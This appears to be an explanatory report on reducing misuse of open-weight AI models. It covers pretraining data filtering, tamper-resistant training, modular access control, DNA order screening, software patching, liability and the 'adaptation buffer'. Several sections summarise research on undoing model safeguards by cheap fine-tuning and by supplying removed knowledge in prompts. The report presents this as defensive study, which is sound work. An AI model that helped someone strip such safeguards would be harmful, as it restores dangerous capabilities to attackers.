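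### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Training a model to refuse requests does not remove its knowledge, so fine-tuning can make that knowledge available again with little effort. If the training data did not cover a subject, an attacker has to teach it to the model.

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the others, they used a two-step filter to remove biology texts that might help someone make a weapon.

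1. A program searches every document for terms from a specialist list. It keeps documents with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts labelled, reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

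The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version that did not show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, while their general knowledge was unaffected.

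The researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. According to the explainer *The Open-Weight Problem*, the filtered models still knew much less about the removed topics than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Some failed even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of the removed topics.

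This protection is cheap to undo, though. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50, and that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues report that their research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. Filtering is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a beginner than to a specialist who already has the data.

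### When the user supplies the information

A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Someone working offline could supply such material from papers saved earlier.

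Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics, stopped models from using the summaries. But every defence failed against an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. That is fair for a single fact in a single paper, but a model might help much more by combining and explaining hundreds of papers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody has directly tested how much a lack of knowledge about a field limits a large model that can look things up.

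Filtering also works better against dangers that depend on detailed knowledge found in a small part of the training data. Removing insults and other toxic text has not reliably made models harder to misuse, probably because a model needs no special facts to be abusive. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking because the knowledge an intruder uses to exploit a flaw also helps a programmer repair it. Testers found that one version of filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

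O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with deliberate errors about dangerous biology to the training data, but the filtered models often did better on the test afterwards. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Training that resists modification

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

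The results for specialised biology models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied protein models, which biologists use to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually publish these models openly. The team trained five models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded viral proteins. The larger models lost more of their ability with viruses and almost none with other proteins. But fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost ability, and it cost at most about $80 for the largest model.

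Developers can also actively suppress a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them for a training step in reverse after every 50 ordinary steps, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

The resulting model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model that had only been through filtering needed 0.10 million, about a twentieth as many. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model tested, so it may be larger still in a leading model. The model kept most of its general ability but lost some knowledge of biology along with the medicine.

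A twentyfold increase sounds impressive until one works out the computing involved.

Operations for fine-tuning ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For this model, that is 6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million, or about 1.3 × 10^16 operations. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about half a minute, compared with less than two seconds after filtering alone. These figures look far worse than those from *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the models were smaller and because predicting medical papers well is easier to relearn than answering hard questions about them. The method is a promising way to strengthen filtering, but nobody has shown that it would stop a determined person.

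Defences added after training remain weaker. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack and found that current defences of this type largely fail.

Filtering deprives vaccine researchers of a useful tool. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this by directing most of what a model learns about a subject such as virology into a small separate module during training. The developer could publish the model without that module and host the complete version for verified laboratories. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. One training run also produced five versions of a model, which would have taken five runs with filtering.

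The attackers in those tests had only about half a million tokens, so the method still needs harder tests. The modules would also need careful guarding, because a thief could send one over a slow connection far more easily than a whole model. In an 800-million-parameter test model, each module had about 49 million parameters, or roughly 100 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rated the methods then available. It placed curating the training data near the top, along with audits in which testers have full access to the weights and can fine-tune the model as an attacker would. The institute's safeguards team calls these ratings best guesses. The 2026 results support both choices. Filtering the training data is still much harder to undo than any safeguard added later, but it is easy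 enough to undo that a developer needs an audit to learn how much danger is left.

### What an offline user still has to do in the open

Running a model offline hides the conversation, but most serious harm happens outside the conversation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that controlling AI misuse will come to resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than nuclear nonproliferation. Defenders in those two fields assume that criminals have good tools, and concentrate on the points where criminals have to interact with other people's systems.

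| Measure | What the offline user still has to do in the open | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Buy made-to-order DNA, or a machine that makes it | Biological attacks that don't need either |
| Repairing software flaws | Connect to the victim's system | Intruders who trick staff into letting them in |
| Early access for defenders | Connect to the victim's system | Flaws that defenders don't find or can't fix in time |
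| Fraud controls | Contact the victim and collect the money | Deception that involves no payment |
| Liability | Cause damage that someone can trace | Culprits whom a court can't find or who can't pay |

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. A supplier that screens orders checks the customer's identity and compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms. It can then refuse a suspicious order or ask what the customer wants the DNA for.

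On 5 November 2026, the United States made a previously voluntary practice mandatory for part of the synthetic DNA market. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by about October 2027.

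Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but criticised its vague wording and its restriction to federally funded researchers. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant. Esvelt hopes suppliers will find it simpler to screen everyone, which is plausible for companies that already have the software and staff. NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could close the gap with legislation already drafted.

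The policy also applies only within the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) expects American rules to spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting those targets would still leave some suppliers that don't screen.

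AI may also make screening harder, since a model could design a harmful protein that doesn't closely resemble a known one. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a watermark in AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can recognise them. This would help with designs from tools that use the watermark, but an offline user could choose a tool that doesn't, so suppliers would still have to assess whether unmarked sequences could be harmful.

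Screening DNA orders covers only one route, since biologists can also alter DNA without ordering it, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which help whatever the source of an outbreak. Customs officers are another possible check. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it.

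### Repairing software before attackers arrive

An offline model can find a software flaw without anyone noticing, but attackers can't use that flaw against a computer whose owner has already installed a patch for it.

To repair a software flaw, someone has to find it, the software's maker has to write a fix, and every owner has to install that fix. AI can greatly speed up the first two steps. Installation is often the slowest, because a hospital or power company has to test the fix first in case it interrupts service. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw is. A government that wants faster repairs may therefore achieve more by paying for technicians at small water companies than by finding many more flaws.

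Early access gives defenders a head start. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, could use Claude Mythos 5 about five months before people could download a model with comparable hacking abilities. A company planning an open-weight release could give security teams the model a few months before everyone else. The choice of partners matters because large technology companies have the staff to use such a model, while the small organisations that depend on old software may never hear of the programme.

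### Fraud controls and liability

A fraudster can use an offline model to write a thousand convincing messages, but still has to deliver them and get paid. Phone companies and email providers can block bulk messages, and banks can delay an unusual payment while they call the customer back on a known number. These checks don't depend on recognising AI text. They fail if a victim insists on paying, and they don't stop a fake recording of a politician, which can cause harm without any payment.

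Liability means making someone pay for harm. Suing the person who misused the model rarely helps, because that person may be hard to find or have no money, and a lawsuit won't deter a terrorist. The law can have more effect on companies that can be found and have assets. If developers had to pay for harm from models they published without reasonable tests, they would have a reason to test. A DNA supplier that ignored an obvious warning, or a company that left a known flaw unfixed for a year, could also be liable.

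Holding developers liable has two serious problems. Other people may have altered the model many times before it caused harm, which makes responsibility hard to assign. The damage from a large attack could also far exceed what a small developer can pay, unless the law required insurance. Holding the owners of vulnerable systems liable avoids the first problem, because a court doesn't need to know which model the attacker used. The White House's AI task force made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

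### Harms without a public step

People can cause some harms without a supplier, network or payment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A person can make and keep such images on one computer. A government that already holds its citizens' messages can also use a local model to search them for dissent without outside help.

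The measures in the table do almost nothing about harms like these. Developers can leave the relevant images out of the training data, and police can prosecute possession when they find it. Neither does much to stop a repressive government from using a model to read its citizens' messages, because that only requires the ability to read, which no developer can filter out.

### The adaptation buffer

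Measures outside the model take time to put in place. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the available time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer begins when it is clear that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

Toner argues that limits on chips can't permanently keep a particular ability, such as helping a beginner make a virus, away from everyone, because matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, so inspectors would start with enrichment plants and eventually have to search people's gardens.

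The real nuclear regime never faced that problem, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that the regime was still enormously costly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling who gets AI becomes less practical as more developers can build it, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses.

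Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous ability on 1 January, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 July. That six-month lag is within the range measured in 2026.

Months of exposure = months until defenders start + months the defence takes − months of lag

A result below zero means that the defence is ready early.

| Defence takes | Defenders start | Defence ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
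| 4 months | 1 January | 1 May | None, with 2 months to spare |
| 4 months | 1 April | 1 August | 1 month |
| 12 months | 1 January | 1 January, a year later | 6 months |
| 12 months | 1 October, three months before the ability appears | 1 October | 3 months |

The four-month defence might be a fix for a widely used program, and the twelve-month defence might be a new screening system for DNA suppliers. The last row shows the value of a forecast. If developers also delayed the open-weight release by three months, the exposure in that row would disappear.

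Toner supports both of these ways of lengthening the buffer, including limited delays to open releases, but opposes trying to restrict access forever. The buffer is also longer against people with less powerful hardware. Models that run on a single gaming card are about a year behind the best models, so the twelve-month defence would be ready just in time against someone who has only that card, but too late against someone with a server.

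A defence can help before it is complete. If half of all suppliers screen their orders, an attacker has fewer places to buy from. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that agencies responsible for power grids, chemical weapons and disease control work with AI safety institutes. The agencies would learn early what new models can do, and the institutes would learn which abilities to test for.

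### Objections to relying on the buffer

Defenders may waste the time, and DNA screening is a discouraging example. In early 2025, OpenAI said that its models were close to helping beginners make known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. The American screening policy will not be fully in force until more than two and a half years after OpenAI's warning, and even then it will cover only researchers with federal funding. According to 王, the government has also assigned enforcement to the National Institute of Standards and Technology without enough extra money. A lag of three to seven months is far too short for a government this slow.

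The buffer can also be shorter than expected. Toner warns that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's disks much better at hacking. Defenders would have no buffer, because the weights would already be widely distributed. Several new threats could also arrive at once, and some defences, such as a vaccine against an unknown virus, may take longer than any realistic delay. Toner accepts that adaptation might fail in these cases but still prefers it to strictly controlling access. The argument also covers only misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to powerful AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

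Extra time helps little against a harm with no known defence, so the case for withholding the weights is much stronger. A developer might reasonably give a few months' notice and then publish a model that is good at finding software flaws, but never publish one that gives a beginner reliable help with a pandemic virus.

Secrecy creates a different problem, because people can't prepare for a danger that nobody is allowed to describe to them. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the deemed-export rule may require American companies to get a licence before they discuss certain test results with a foreign biosecurity expert. A licence can take a month or more, while companies often finish their tests within weeks, so they may leave the expert out or test less. In the example above, the four-month defence could be delayed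 by a month twice before anyone was exposed, but the twelve-month defence would have no room for delay.

Some secrecy is still useful. Monrad and colleagues want to keep attackers unsure which DNA suppliers might let a dangerous order through, and publishing a model's full answers about a virus would spread the information that worried testers. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a standing exception that would let approved organisations share test results with vetted foreign specialists. A hospital planner needs much less detail than those specialists, only what kind of attack may become easier and roughly when. A developer can announce that without explaining how to carry out the attack.
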